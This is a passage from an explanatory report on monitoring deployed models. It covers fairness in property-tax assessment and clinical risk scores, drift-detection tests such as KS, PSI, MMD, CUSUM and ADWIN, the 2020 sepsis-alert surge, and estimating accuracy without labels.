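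In *Fairness Drift*, Liu (2026) used this schedule to estimate the new system's effect. For each home sold, Liu calculated the ratio of the county's value to the sale price, then measured how steeply that ratio fell as prices rose. On a logarithmic scale, the slope in Chicago was −0.43 in 2020. At that slope, if the county valued a $200,000 home at its full price, it would typically value a $400,000 home in the same township, in a neighbourhood with a similar racial makeup, at about $297,000.

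Liu used a method called difference-in-differences, subtracting the change in the suburbs' slope from the change in Chicago's over the same months after the 2021 revaluation. The suburbs did not yet have the new system. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that changed the slope equally across the county, such as a general change in the housing market. The result is reliable only if, without the new system, Chicago's slope would have changed in the same way as the suburbs'.

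In Chicago, the slope rose by 0.216, which removed about half of the regressivity. The county would now value the $400,000 home in the example at about $345,000. The change appeared in the first quarter, lasted for the two years Liu followed and remained after owners' appeals. The typical error in the county's values also fell, from 40% of the sale price to 28%.

There was no such gain in the suburbs when the system was first introduced there. The estimated change was 0.042 in the north and 0.007 in the south, and neither was clearly different from zero. The northern suburbs had less to correct, since their slope was only about half as steep as Chicago's and the typical error was already down to 17%.

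The southern suburbs had been as regressive as Chicago in 2017, but prices there then rose very unevenly. By 2022, they had nearly doubled in the cheapest fifth of neighbourhoods and had risen by about a quarter in the most expensive fifth. An invented example shows how this affects fairness while the county's values stay fixed:

| | Cheaper home | More expensive home |
|---|---|---|
| County's value, unchanged | $160,000 | $400,000 |
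| Sale price at first | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| Ratio at first | 160% | 100% |
| Sale price later | $200,000 | $500,000 |
| Ratio later | 80% | 80% |

The gap disappears although nobody has changed a value. The effect was smaller in the southern suburbs, where the slope flattened from −0.46 to −0.38 before the county replaced its 2017 values. If the prices of cheap homes had instead risen more slowly than those of expensive ones, the same process would have made the tax less fair.

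Price growth in the cheapest southern neighbourhoods then slowed from 19% in 2022 to 4% in 2023. The new system had learned from the boom, and its values for the neighbourhoods that had risen fastest tended to be too high. In Chicago, prices in such neighbourhoods kept rising after the revaluation, so the system's values there were too low. Many of these neighbourhoods were cheap, so this forecasting error was part of the reason Chicago's tax became less regressive.

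The evidence that the new system helped Chicago is fairly good. The new assessor had revalued the northern suburbs in 2019 and the southern suburbs in 2020 without the new system, and the slope changed by only 0.002 in the north and 0.052 in the south. Chicago's 2021 values also included an adjustment to reduce regressivity, but about 70% of the improvement in the slope remained when the county left that adjustment out in 2024. Still, the county changed its model, data and procedures together, so Liu can't say which mattered most.

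There were also only three areas to compare. Liu's preferred test, which accounts for the small number of areas, gives a p-value of 0.03 for the main estimate and 0.08 for a version that leaves out race. The explanation for the suburbs is more tentative than the Chicago result. The same system did reduce regressivity in the northern suburbs when the county revalued them again in 2025, with an estimated gain of 0.105, so finding no gain at one revaluation doesn't mean there will be none at the next.

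Among homes that sold for the same price, the old system gave lower values to those in neighbourhoods with more Black and Hispanic residents, because it relied heavily on neighbourhood averages. The new system seems to have reduced this difference by about a third, although the estimate is uncertain. So it probably helped owners of cheap homes while raising values in minority neighbourhoods relative to equally priced homes elsewhere. A monitor would need to track both slopes to detect both effects.

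Some of the measured slope would remain even if all the county's valuations were right. A home's ratio looks low when an eager buyer pays more than the home is worth, and high when an owner in a hurry sells for less. The ratio therefore falls as the sale price rises.

### What an unequal result can show

The same caution applies to disaggregated evaluation, which means measuring a model's performance separately for each group. The veterans' study is an example. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, argue that a gap found this way need not mean the model is unfair. Their argument runs as follows:

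1. Suppose the data represent the population well, the labels are correct, and a model predicts each person's risk as accurately as its inputs allow.
2. The groups may still differ in how many people are at high or low risk, for example because one group lives with more pollution or has worse access to care.
3. Measures such as sensitivity and specificity depend on that mix.
4. So even the best possible model will usually perform differently across the groups.

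Suppose a model correctly gives some people a 5% risk of disease and others a 40% risk, and the hospital follows up everyone at 40%. For 1,000 people in each of two groups, the results might be:

| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| People at 5% risk | 800 | 500 |
| People at 40% risk | 200 | 500 |
| People with the disease | 120 | 225 |
| True positive rate | 67% | 89% |
| False positive rate | 14% | 39% |
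| Positive predictive value | 40% | 40% |
| Missed cases | 40 | 25 |
| False flags | 120 | 300 |

Equalized odds fails badly, although the scores are right for everyone and the hospital treats equal risks equally. Retraining on the same inputs wouldn't help. To equalise the error rates, the hospital would have to treat people with the same risk differently because of their group.

Pfohl and colleagues recommend adding a controlled evaluation. The team reweights the whole population to match one group's mix of inputs, then compares the model's performance on the reweighted population with its performance on that group. In the example, reweighting the combined population to match group C's mix of 80% low-risk and 20% high-risk people gives a true positive rate of 67%, the same as in C, so the difference in mix explains the whole gap. If a gap remained, people with the same inputs might have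 different risks in different groups.

They tried this on the Census tasks described earlier, comparing racial and ethnic groups. Differences in inputs explained more of the performance gaps in predicting income than in predicting public health insurance. For insurance, adding people's group to the model's inputs improved predictions for nearly every group.

However, a bad model can pass this test. Suppose a model ignores group membership and is badly wrong about everyone over 80, because its training data included few people of that age. It will perform worse for a group with a larger share of people over 80. Reweighting gives the comparison population the same share, so the gap disappears. Age statistically explains the gap, but better training data could have reduced it.

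The argument also depends on correct labels and representative data. For example, reweighting would not have exposed the bias in the medical-spending software, because spending was the wrong label.

Pfohl and colleagues usefully separate a gap caused by poor predictions from one that would remain even with perfect use of the inputs. The second kind can still be harmful. They say that fairness depends on how a policy that uses the model affects people, and that an accurate model can make disparities worse. In the example, the hospital misses one in three sick people in group C and one in nine in group D. It also gives 300 healthy people in D a needless follow-up, compared with 120 in C. If the follow-up is a biopsy, that difference is serious, even though the model's scores are correct.

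People who insist on equal performance and people who accept the best available predictions may therefore disagree more about what the hospital owes its patients than about the model. The hospital could buy a better test for people at 5% risk, which would find some of the 40 missed cases in C, or use a gentler follow-up that does less harm to the 300 healthy people in D.

The same applies when a gap opens over time. Suppose both groups had D's mix of risks at launch, and C's mix changed later. A controlled evaluation would correctly show that the mix explains the gap, and the hospital would know not to spend money on retraining with the same inputs. But the hospital would still miss 40 cases per 1,000 people in C, up from 25.

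## Detecting change in inputs and outputs

Most automatic monitoring starts with a patient's inputs and the model's score because they are available immediately, whereas labels often arrive late or never.

### Comparing two windows

The usual tool is a two-sample test, which has four steps:

1. Take one sample from the reference window and one from the current window.
2. Calculate a number that measures how much they differ.
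3. Work out how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large if nothing had changed. This is the p-value.
4. Raise an alarm if the p-value is below a limit, usually 0.05.

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its patients' ages have changed:

| Age | Reference | Current | Reference, running total | Current, running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 30% | 20% | 30% | 20% |
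| 40 to 64 | 40% | 35% | 70% | 55% |
| 65 and over | 30% | 45% | 100% | 100% |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test uses the largest gap between the two running totals, which is 15 percentage points here. (The full test checks every age, not just the edges of the bands.) With 1,000 patients in each window, any gap above about 6 points is significant, so the test flags the change. With 100 patients in each, the gap would have to exceed 19 points, so the test would miss the same change.

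The population stability index (PSI), which is popular in banking, adds up one term for each band:

PSI = sum of (current share − reference share) × ln(current share / reference share)

The three bands contribute 0.041, 0.007 and 0.061, for a total PSI of about 0.11, which is below a common alarm limit of 0.2. The result would be the same for 100 patients or a million, because neither the formula nor the limit depends on sample size.

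### Changes that single-feature tests miss

Both tests compare one feature at a time, so they can't detect a change in how features occur together. Suppose half of a hospital's patients have a fever and half have low blood pressure. In the reference window, a quarter have both, a quarter have neither and the rest have one or the other. In the current window, half have both and half have neither. Each is as common as before, so single-feature tests detect nothing, although the share of patients with both, a dangerous combination, has doubled.

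Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole records. It needs a rule, called a kernel, that scores the similarity of two records, from 1 for identical records down to 0 for very different ones. Then:

MMD² = average similarity within the reference + average similarity within the current data − 2 × average similarity between the two

In the example, a simple kernel might score a pair of patients 1 if they have the same symptoms and 0 otherwise. Two random reference patients match 25% of the time, two current patients 50% of the time, and one patient from each window 25% of the time. MMD² is therefore 0.25 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.25, whereas two identical populations would give zero. To get a p-value, software pools the records, splits them at random into two new groups and recalculates MMD², perhaps 999 times. If only a few of these random splits produce a value at least as large as the original,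 the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Another approach is to train a classifier to tell old records from new ones. The team trains it on half of the data from each window and tests it on the other half. If nothing has changed, it should be right about half the time. In the example, it could learn to label records with exactly one symptom as old and all others as new, which would make it right 75% of the time. Staff can then start by examining the records it rates most likely to be new. But this approach needs a lot of data.

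*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared these methods on two standard image collections with many kinds of artificial change. The classifier detected 21% of the changes with 100 new images and 67% with 10,000. Running KS tests on the outputs of the image-recognition model itself worked best overall, detecting 47% with 100 images and 79% with 10,000.

### Watching the model's outputs

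Outputs are convenient to test because a model reduces an image or a long medical record to a few scores. Output tests also aren't triggered by changes that don't affect those scores, such as a new logo in the corner of every X-ray if the model doesn't use logos. However, they miss changes that should affect the scores but don't. For example, a model that cannot recognise a new disease may give the same mix of scores after the disease arrives.

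In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (2026), Badea, Rotaru and colleagues tested this difference on two chest X-ray models. One monitor tracked each model's representation (the numbers it computes from an image before its final scores), and another tracked the scores. Under 30 simulated changes, such as blur, rotation and altered brightness, the representation monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the score monitor in 52%. They then altered the representation in six ways that left every score the same, and only the representation monitor raised an alarm, doing so all six times.

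The representation monitor was not always the more sensitive of the two. When Badea and colleagues shifted the scores of two other models directly, the score monitor detected all four of the larger shifts and the representation monitor detected none. A hospital that can run both monitors should do so, and should keep their alarms separate because they mean different things.

Neither input monitoring nor output monitoring can detect a pure concept shift, such as a slang word that turns from a greeting into an insult, because the inputs and the scores stay the same. When either monitor raises an alarm, operators need other evidence to establish whether the model is making more errors.

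### Repeated tests and very large samples

A test at the 5% significance level raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. If a hospital runs it every day on fresh data, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%, and the hospital should expect about 18 in a year. If it tests 20 unrelated features each day, it will get at least one false alarm on 64% of days when nothing has changed.

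The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the limit by the number of tests. For 20 features, the limit falls from 0.05 to 0.0025, and the chance of a false alarm on any given day returns to about 5%. However, the correction makes the tests less sensitive. In the age example with 1,000 patients, the gap needed for an alarm rises from about 6 points to about 8.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, ran five detectors on 30 days of census records in which nothing had changed. PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on about 12 days with 150, and on fewer than two with 200. These results roughly match the PSI formula. With ten bands and a large reference sample, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.18 in a batch of 50, close to the alarm threshold of 0.2.

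Singh then raised the recorded ages gradually, by up to 20 years over ten days, with 200 records a day. KS detected the change after two days on average and the classifier after six. MMD never detected it. MMD depends on distances between whole records, so a change in one column can have little effect on the result, especially if other columns contain much larger numbers. When ages rose by only five years, KS took more than seven days and the classifier also failed to detect the change.

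Singh's false-alarm figures for KS are harder to trust. A daily test at the 5% level should produce about 1.5 false alarms in 30 days, but the tables show 0.4 or fewer at every batch size. The tables also show identical counts with and without the Bonferroni correction, although the text describes a substantial reduction in false alarms from the correction.

With very large samples, almost any real difference becomes statistically significant. With 100,000 patients in each window, the KS test would raise an alarm over a gap of 0.7 percentage points. Rabanser and colleagues found an example in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Its training and test images are supposed to be interchangeable, but the sixes in one set lean slightly to the right. The difference had a p-value of 0.00000000027 but did not harm the model. A monitor with plenty of data should therefore raise an alarm only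 if the change also exceeds a minimum size, such as 5 percentage points.

### CUSUM and the sepsis alerts of 2020

Testing each window separately throws away useful information, because several slightly high weeks in a row are more suspicious than one. Sequential monitoring carries evidence forward as new data arrive. The best-known method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − target − slack)

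Here x_t is the latest value, the target is its normal level, and the slack is an excess small enough to ignore. S_t is a running total that starts at zero, and the alarm sounds when it rises above a set limit. (JMP's *Statistical Details for CUSUM Control Charts* calls the slack the "reference value" and the limit the "decision interval".) The total can't fall below zero, so a long period at or below the target doesn't cancel out a later rise. A second total with the signs reversed can detect falls. x_t can be an average input, a flag rate or a fairness gap.

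The method can be tried on a real series from the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts from an earlier version of the Epic Sepsis Model in four health systems, with the hospitals aligned by the date of their first COVID-19 case. The table uses a target of 9% of patients with an alert and a slack of one percentage point.

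| Week begins (days from first case) | Patients | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert | S_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −14 | 10,001 | 956 | 10% | 0 |
| −7 | 10,189 | 894 | 9% | 0 |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% | 0 |
| 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% | 1 |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% | 6 |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% | 17 |

The alarm sounds in the week that begins on day 14 if the limit is 4, and a week later if the limit is 8. The number of alerts alone would have looked normal in the week that began on day 7, because the hospitals had fewer patients.

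Between the week that began three weeks before the first case and the last week in the table, alerts per day rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. Nurses at the University of Michigan reported too many alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020, in the fourth week after its first COVID-19 admission. On these pooled figures, a CUSUM chart with the lower limit would have detected the change about a week earlier at most.

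The volume of alerts was a good reason to investigate, but the hospital could not determine from it what was wrong. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and many of the extra alerts may have been correct. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy. Even correct alerts can be a problem if staff have no time to respond or if the usual response is designed for bacterial sepsis rather than COVID-19.

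### False alarms against delay

Three quantities describe how well a sequential monitor works. The false-alarm rate is the share of checks that raise an alarm when nothing has changed. The average run length is the expected number of checks before an alarm. This number should be high when nothing has changed and low after a change, according to the CUSUM guide from SAS, a statistical software company. Detection delay is the time between the start of a change and the alarm.

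For a test that treats each day separately, the average run length when nothing has changed is 1 divided by the false-alarm rate. A 5% daily test therefore gives a false alarm every 20 days on average. The calculation for CUSUM is more complicated, so the figures below come from standard approximations. They assume that daily values vary independently around the target in a bell-shaped pattern, and that the slack is half a standard deviation (a measure of how much the values usually vary).

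| Alarm limit, in standard deviations | Average time to a false alarm | Average delay after a rise of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 120 days | 6 days |
| 4 | 340 days | 8 days |
| 5 | 940 days | 10 days |

Raising the limit from 3 to 5 makes false alarms about eight times rarer and adds only four days of delay. That trade-off suits a tax office, but perhaps not a hospital where a faulty model could miss patients every day. Testing each day separately, with a false alarm every 340 days, would take about 25 days to detect the same rise, compared with eight for CUSUM. For a sudden jump of three standard deviations, the two methods are about equally fast. In real hospitals, values often follow a weekly pattern or stay high for several days, so false alarms can be more frequent than those in the table. A hospital should check its settings on its own past data.

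### Windows that change their own length

*Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) introduced ADWIN, which needs neither the target that CUSUM requires nor the fixed window that a two-sample test requires. It keeps a window of recent values, whose length it chooses from the data, and looks for a point where the averages before and after differ by more than chance would explain. If it finds one, it drops the values before that point. The window therefore grows while conditions are stable, which makes the average more precise, and shrinks after a change. Bifet and Gavaldà proved limits on how often ADWIN raises false alarms and misses changes.

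These limits don't guarantee a quick response. *What Changed?* (2026) tested detectors on artificial data streams of 20,000 cases with a change halfway through. ADWIN had a false-alarm rate of 18% and missed 60% of the changes in one family of streams. When it detected a change, the delay ranged from 56 to 5,320 cases. At 100 patients a day, that is from less than a day to almost two months.

In tests on simple artificial data streams, each repeated only ten times, the detector proposed in *What Changed?* gave no false alarms and detected every change, with delays of 500 to 1,650 cases. Real data would be a harder test. A variant designed to be checked at any time without increasing false alarms took about 20% longer to respond.

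### Tests on medical images

Monitors usually catch abrupt changes in medical images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* describes a method that detected a switch from adults' to children's chest X-rays in a simulated stream of 100 images a day. However, detection depends on the size and kind of change. In *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support*, a KS test gave strong evidence of a change when images came from a different manufacturer's machines (p below 0.001) but only weak evidence when they came from the emergency department (p = 0.05), although the model ranked images less well in both cases.

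*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) is an influential test of drift detection on real change. It used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada. The monitor applied MMD to a compressed version of each image together with a model's scores for 14 conditions. It compared samples of 500 images from separate 30-day periods and detected the arrival of COVID-19, though with a delay. The model's area under the curve hardly changed, but software had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and the pandemic could have affected those labels too.

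Kore and colleagues also artificially changed the mix of patients in samples of 4,000 images. Replacing 5% of a sample with patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger an alarm, but it took 30% for patients over 65. This may be partly because young adults made up only 6% of patients, so adding 5% nearly doubled their share, while patients over 65 already made up 62%. Group size can't be the whole explanation, because the monitor was better at detecting extra inpatients, who were the majority, than extra outpatients. These results show that a monitor can be much slower to detect a change in one group than in another.

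Sample size strongly affected whether the monitor detected a change. With 4,000 images, it raised an alarm only when at least 40% of the sample had been replaced with images of men, and with 500 images it raised none even at 50%. A large hospital might take 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small one could need months.

### Monitoring across hospitals without sharing patients' data

Pooling results from several hospitals could help, but privacy rules limit the movement of patient records. In federated monitoring, software analyses the data inside each hospital and sends only summaries to a shared dashboard. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tried this in a simulation at two NHS trusts, with two commercial chest X-ray tools and past images, 898 at one site and 564 at the other. Some of the researchers work for Newton's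 Tree, which makes the monitoring platform.

The platform monitored the images, the tools' findings, and how often human readers accepted those findings. At the first site, it flagged 78 images as unusual, and 90% of these had a real quality issue, such as a badly positioned patient or a medical device in view. The number flagged means little, because the team set the cutoff for flagging near the 90th percentile of the same images' scores. The platform would have flagged almost a tenth of them even if every image had been good.

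For the findings, Luis and colleagues used CUSUM charts that adjusted for each patient's age and sex and looked for a doubling or halving of the odds of a positive result. They set each chart's limit by simulation so that a stable tool would have about a 5% chance of triggering a false alarm during the study. Most findings stayed stable, but four gave a signal, including a rise in suspected masses in the middle of the chest. These signals could easily be false alarms because the team did not correct for the number of charts. Monitoring 20 findings in both directions, for example, would produce two false signals on average.

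Readers at the first site accepted the tools' findings at a steady rate over ten sessions. At the second site, the estimated rate rose from about 70% to about 83%. Readers there may have learned when to trust the findings, or they may have stopped checking them carefully. Without correct diagnoses to compare against, the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

The platform also kept raw monitoring data for only 30 days, and the team collected the second site's data too late, so the team could report on images and findings at only one of the two hospitals. The study is good evidence that hospitals can run such a system while keeping patients' records on site. Nobody deliberately introduced a fault, however, so the study provides little evidence that the system would detect a failing model.

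### Telling a fault from an ordinary change

People who run these systems say that detecting a change is the easy part. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups with 37 practitioners from six organisations in banking, financial technology, industry and online retail. The main signal was model outputs, which six of the seven groups tracked. But outputs react to almost everything, including broken data, new customers and public holidays. One participant said of the measures, "Tricky thing is, they naturally go up or down."

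Faults in the data were the most common kind of failure, and they could be hard to trace. One team took about two weeks to trace a rise in false positives to a changed setting several steps earlier in the process. Another team discovered after a few months that a filter had been discarding a quarter of its data.

One team got clearer signals by treating a change as serious only if several measures moved together, such as more missing values in an input and a shift in predictions. It also looked at its data group by group. When every group changed at once, though in different ways, the team suspected an internal fault, since a sales campaign would more likely have affected only some groups. The cause turned out to be an outage in a system that supplied its data.

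Most teams lacked a record of events outside the model. Each time an alarm sounded, they asked business analysts about holidays, campaigns and supply problems, but they rarely recorded the answers where the monitor could use them. One team's model had retrained on data from a temporary event and performed worse when the event ended. Teams recorded changes to their own software and settings but usually didn't link those records to the alarms. These findings rest on people's recollections at only six organisations, but they fit the wider literature.

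A review of 94 studies by some of the same researchers, Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025), in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, gives an example of what context adds. A website uses a model to predict which customers will leave, and visits by younger users suddenly drop. The statistical alarm would be the same in each of these cases:

| Cause | Record that would help to identify it | Sensible response |
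|---|---|---|
| A marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers | Campaign calendar | Wait |
| A competitor's sale that changes how young people shop | Market news | Retrain the model |
| A change in data format that corrupts the input | Data error logs | Repair the data |

A hospital could start by marking the dates of new machines, software updates, changes to diagnostic rules and local outbreaks on the chart of the monitor's results. If the flag rate jumped on the day a new blood analyser arrived, staff would know to check the analyser first.

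## Telling harmful shifts from harmless ones when labels are scarce

A drift detector's alarm doesn't establish whether a shift is harmful, meaning that it pushes the model's error or cost above a limit set in advance. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, write the condition as:

current risk > reference risk + ε

Here ε (epsilon) is the increase in error rate the operator will tolerate. If a model was wrong in 10% of cases at launch and the operator tolerates five more percentage points, a shift is harmful once the error rate passes 15%. The operator can also set a fixed limit, such as an accuracy of at least 80%, which is safer for a clinic whose model may have worked badly from the start.

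The size of a change is a poor predictor of the harm it does. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small network on clean images of handwritten digits, then tested it on altered ones. Drawing a zigzag line across the digit, which is obvious to a person, did not consistently raise the error rate above the limit. Moving the digit within the frame, which looks like the mildest change, increased errors the most.

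The same kind of shift can be harmless for one model and harmful for another. In one simulated population, the share of positive cases falls from 70% to 30%, but the two classes are easy to tell apart, so the error rate of the best model for the old mix rises only from about 2% to 3%. In another, the classes overlap and the share rises from 25% to 75%, which doubles the error rate from about 13% to 26%.

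### Why no monitor without labels can catch every harmful shift

The limit follows from a short argument:

1. A monitor without labels receives only the inputs and whatever it calculates from them, including the model's scores.
2. If two communities send the same mix of inputs, those calculations come out the same for both, apart from chance.
3. The correct answers in the two communities can still differ.
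4. The model's error rate can therefore be below the limit in one community and above it in the other.
5. The monitor responds to both in the same way, so it either misses the harm in one or raises a false alarm in the other.

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) states the second step mathematically: if P(X) stays the same, the distribution of any statistic calculated from X also stays the same, even if P(Y | X) changes.

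Changes in cultural meaning fit this pattern. In the earlier slang example, a model that leaves every post up has an error rate of 10% in community A and 70% in community B. If the limit is 20%, the model is acceptable in A and harmful in B, even though the posts and scores are identical.

A change in a word's meaning often shows up in the data. A word that has become an insult may start to appear beside other insults or draw angrier replies, and a monitor that tracks those things might raise an alarm. But such signs aren't guaranteed, and someone still has to ask readers what the word now means.

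Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that nobody can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in a new setting unless assumptions about the shift determine P(Y | X) there. This holds even with complete knowledge of the old labeled data and the new inputs. Therefore, no single method works for every kind of shift.

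The test with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 shows why. Suppose its flag rate falls from 17% to 11.4%, and the hospital knows nothing else about its new patients. For 1,000 patients, two standard assumptions give these rounded results:

| | If covariate shift | If label shift |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 54 | 16 |
| False flags | 60 | 98 |
| Missed cases | 21 | 4 |
| Error rate | 8.2% | 10.2% |

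Under covariate shift, 47% of flagged patients are still sick. Under label shift, sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but the disease has become rarer. If the hospital's limit is 10 missed cases per 1,000 patients, the shift is harmful if it is covariate shift and harmless if it is label shift, and we can't tell from the flags which one occurred.

### What label-free methods assume

Every label-free method escapes this result by ruling out some of the possibilities:

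| Method | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Reweight old labeled cases to match the new inputs | The same input has the same chance of each answer, and the old cases cover the new inputs |
| Reweight old cases to match new outcome frequencies | The inputs typical of each outcome stay the same |
| Estimate accuracy from confidence | Confidence relates to accuracy as it did before |
| Measure disagreement between plausible models | The correct answers stay the same |
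| Match each new case to an old labeled one | The change altered the recorded inputs but not the outcomes |

*Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) uses the matching approach, and its guarantee holds only if the shift approximately preserves labels. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) is less restrictive, allowing the outcomes and a few inputs to change together. Newer work still relies on assumptions. For example, *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026), which estimates the accuracy of image classifiers, assumes covariate shift.

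These assumptions are often reasonable when the shift comes from a new scanner or an older population. They are false when a word's meaning has changed, and unlabeled data can't show this.

### Estimating accuracy from the model's confidence

Many classifiers attach a confidence to each answer. A simple estimator, which *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (2023) calls difference of confidence, assumes that accuracy falls by as much as average confidence does. If average confidence drops from 0.85 to 0.80, estimated accuracy drops by five percentage points.

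Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence, or ATC, which has three steps:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on labeled cases from the old setting, say 80%.
2. Find the confidence level that 80% of those cases exceed, say 0.70.
3. Count the share of new, unlabeled cases above 0.70. If it is 72%, the estimated accuracy is 72%.

The estimate is good as long as the number of wrong answers above the threshold roughly equals the number of right answers below it. The threshold is chosen so that this is true on the old data.

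Garg and colleagues tested ATC on image and text collections, including ImageNet, CIFAR and WILDS. The shifts were artificial corruptions, re-created datasets and new subpopulations. ATC's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The old threshold worked surprisingly well on new data in these experiments, but the researchers acknowledge that ATC must fail on some shifts. It also provides an estimate, not a statistical test, so it doesn't control the rate of false alarms.

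*Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) presents a method for estimating a model's performance under gradual shifts. The method links each batch of unlabeled data to the previous one, carries the original labels forward along these links, and reports how uncertain the estimate is. Operators can collect new labels when uncertainty is high. But the method can miss a change in a word's meaning if the posts stay the same, because the links won't change either.

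### Disagreement between plausible models

Many models can fit the same training data about equally well and still give different answers on unfamiliar cases. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use this in a method called D3M, short for Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring:

1. During training, the last layer of the network learns a range of plausible settings instead of a single one. The deployed model's answer comes from averaging over that range.
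2. Before deployment, software takes a random batch of cases from the original setting, draws many alternative sets of answers from the range, and records the highest rate of disagreement with the deployed model. It repeats this for many batches.
3. After deployment, it does the same for a batch of new cases and raises an alarm if the disagreement is higher than in, say, 90% of the original batches.

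Suppose three alternative sets of answers for 50 patients differ from the deployed model's answers for 4, 6 and 9 patients. The highest disagreement is 9 / 50 = 18%. If the highest disagreement was below 14% in 90% of the original batches, this batch triggers the alarm. When nothing has changed, about 10% of batches should trigger a false alarm.

Nguyen and colleagues compared D3M with seven other methods on three shifts known to make models worse. One moved a heart-disease model between hospitals, and another moved a cancer-detection model to tissue slides from different hospitals. The third used CIFAR-10.1, a collection of photographs made to imitate the older CIFAR-10. The table shows how often four of the methods raised an alarm with batches of 10 and 50 cases.

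| Method | Heart disease (10 / 50) | CIFAR-10.1 (10 / 50) | Tissue slides (10 / 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 38% / 69% | 40% / 74% | 89% / 99% |
| Detectron, an earlier disagreement method | 24% / 82% | 37% / 83% | 97% / 96% |
| Classifier that separates old from new data | 15% / 98% | 3% / 4% | 11% / 59% |
| MMD with a learned kernel | 9% / 27% | 24% / 5% | 42% / 69% |

CIFAR-10.1 is an example of a small but harmful shift. With 50 images, the classifier and MMD raised the alarm no more often than expected if nothing had changed, while both disagreement methods usually detected the shift. On heart disease, however, the classifier was the best of the four, and D3M's results varied widely between runs. D3M's main advantage over Detectron is that it needs neither the original training data nor any retraining after deployment.

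The team also tested a harmless shift, using hospital records and a model that predicts death within 14 days. They trained the model on data from before 2018, and its performance hardly changed in later half-years. D3M raised few false alarms over that period. When the team instead trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and then added older patients, performance fell and all the methods detected the shift.

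The mathematical case for D3M is weaker than these results. Nguyen and colleagues assume that the correct answers stay the same, which excludes changes in meaning. They try to show that a large enough rise in disagreement implies a rise in error. Their proof requires disagreement to rise by at least twice the distance between the old and new input distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of cases. But disagreement can't rise by more than that distance, so no real shift can meet the condition. D3M may therefore raise an alarm over a harmless shift, despite its good record in the hospital experiments.

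### Separating a changed population from a broken data pipeline

A fault in the software that prepares a model's inputs can look just like a change in the population. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a music-streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. When people listen less, more of them are likely to leave. But the data look similar when a failed link between two tables fills the listening records with zeros, even though subscribers are no more likely to leave than before.

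The team simulated both problems and estimated the model's F1 score without new labels. The table shows the average error of two estimators, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Cause of the change | Reweighting old cases | Matching new cases to old ones |
|---|---|---|
| People listened less | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Half the listening records became zeros | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each estimator works well only when its assumption about the cause is right. The proposed method handles both data faults and population changes by recreating current conditions on old cases with known labels. Engineers first use system logs to find the fault, then damage the old records in the same way, for example by deleting the same share of age values. Next, they reweight those records to match the current population, using only variables that the fault didn't affect. Running the model on the reweighted records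 gives an estimate of its current performance. Running it again with one fault repaired shows how much that repair would help.

Leest and colleagues tested this on 12 standard prediction tasks and on data about subscriptions, trip durations and loans, with simulated faults. For subscriptions with missing data, the average error in the estimated F1 score was 6.8 percentage points, compared with 9.9 for reweighting alone and 11.2 for assuming no change. The method was usually the most accurate, but for loans with missing data, assuming no change gave a better estimate of the F1 score.

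A 12-week demonstration showed how the estimates could guide repairs. In week 6, a failed table link affected many subscribers, but repairing it would have helped little, while correcting a payment code would have helped most. In week 8, the method missed a sharp fall in performance that occurred as the rate at which people left nearly doubled. Leest and colleagues could not establish the cause. The method cannot recreate a change in outcomes that does not affect the variables it uses. Most of the tests also assumed that engineers had already identified every fault.

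### Sequential tests on labeled cases

With labels, a monitor can measure harm directly, without assuming a particular kind of shift. Podkopaev and Ramdas calculate an upper bound on the reference error rate and a lower bound on the current one. They raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than the tolerance.

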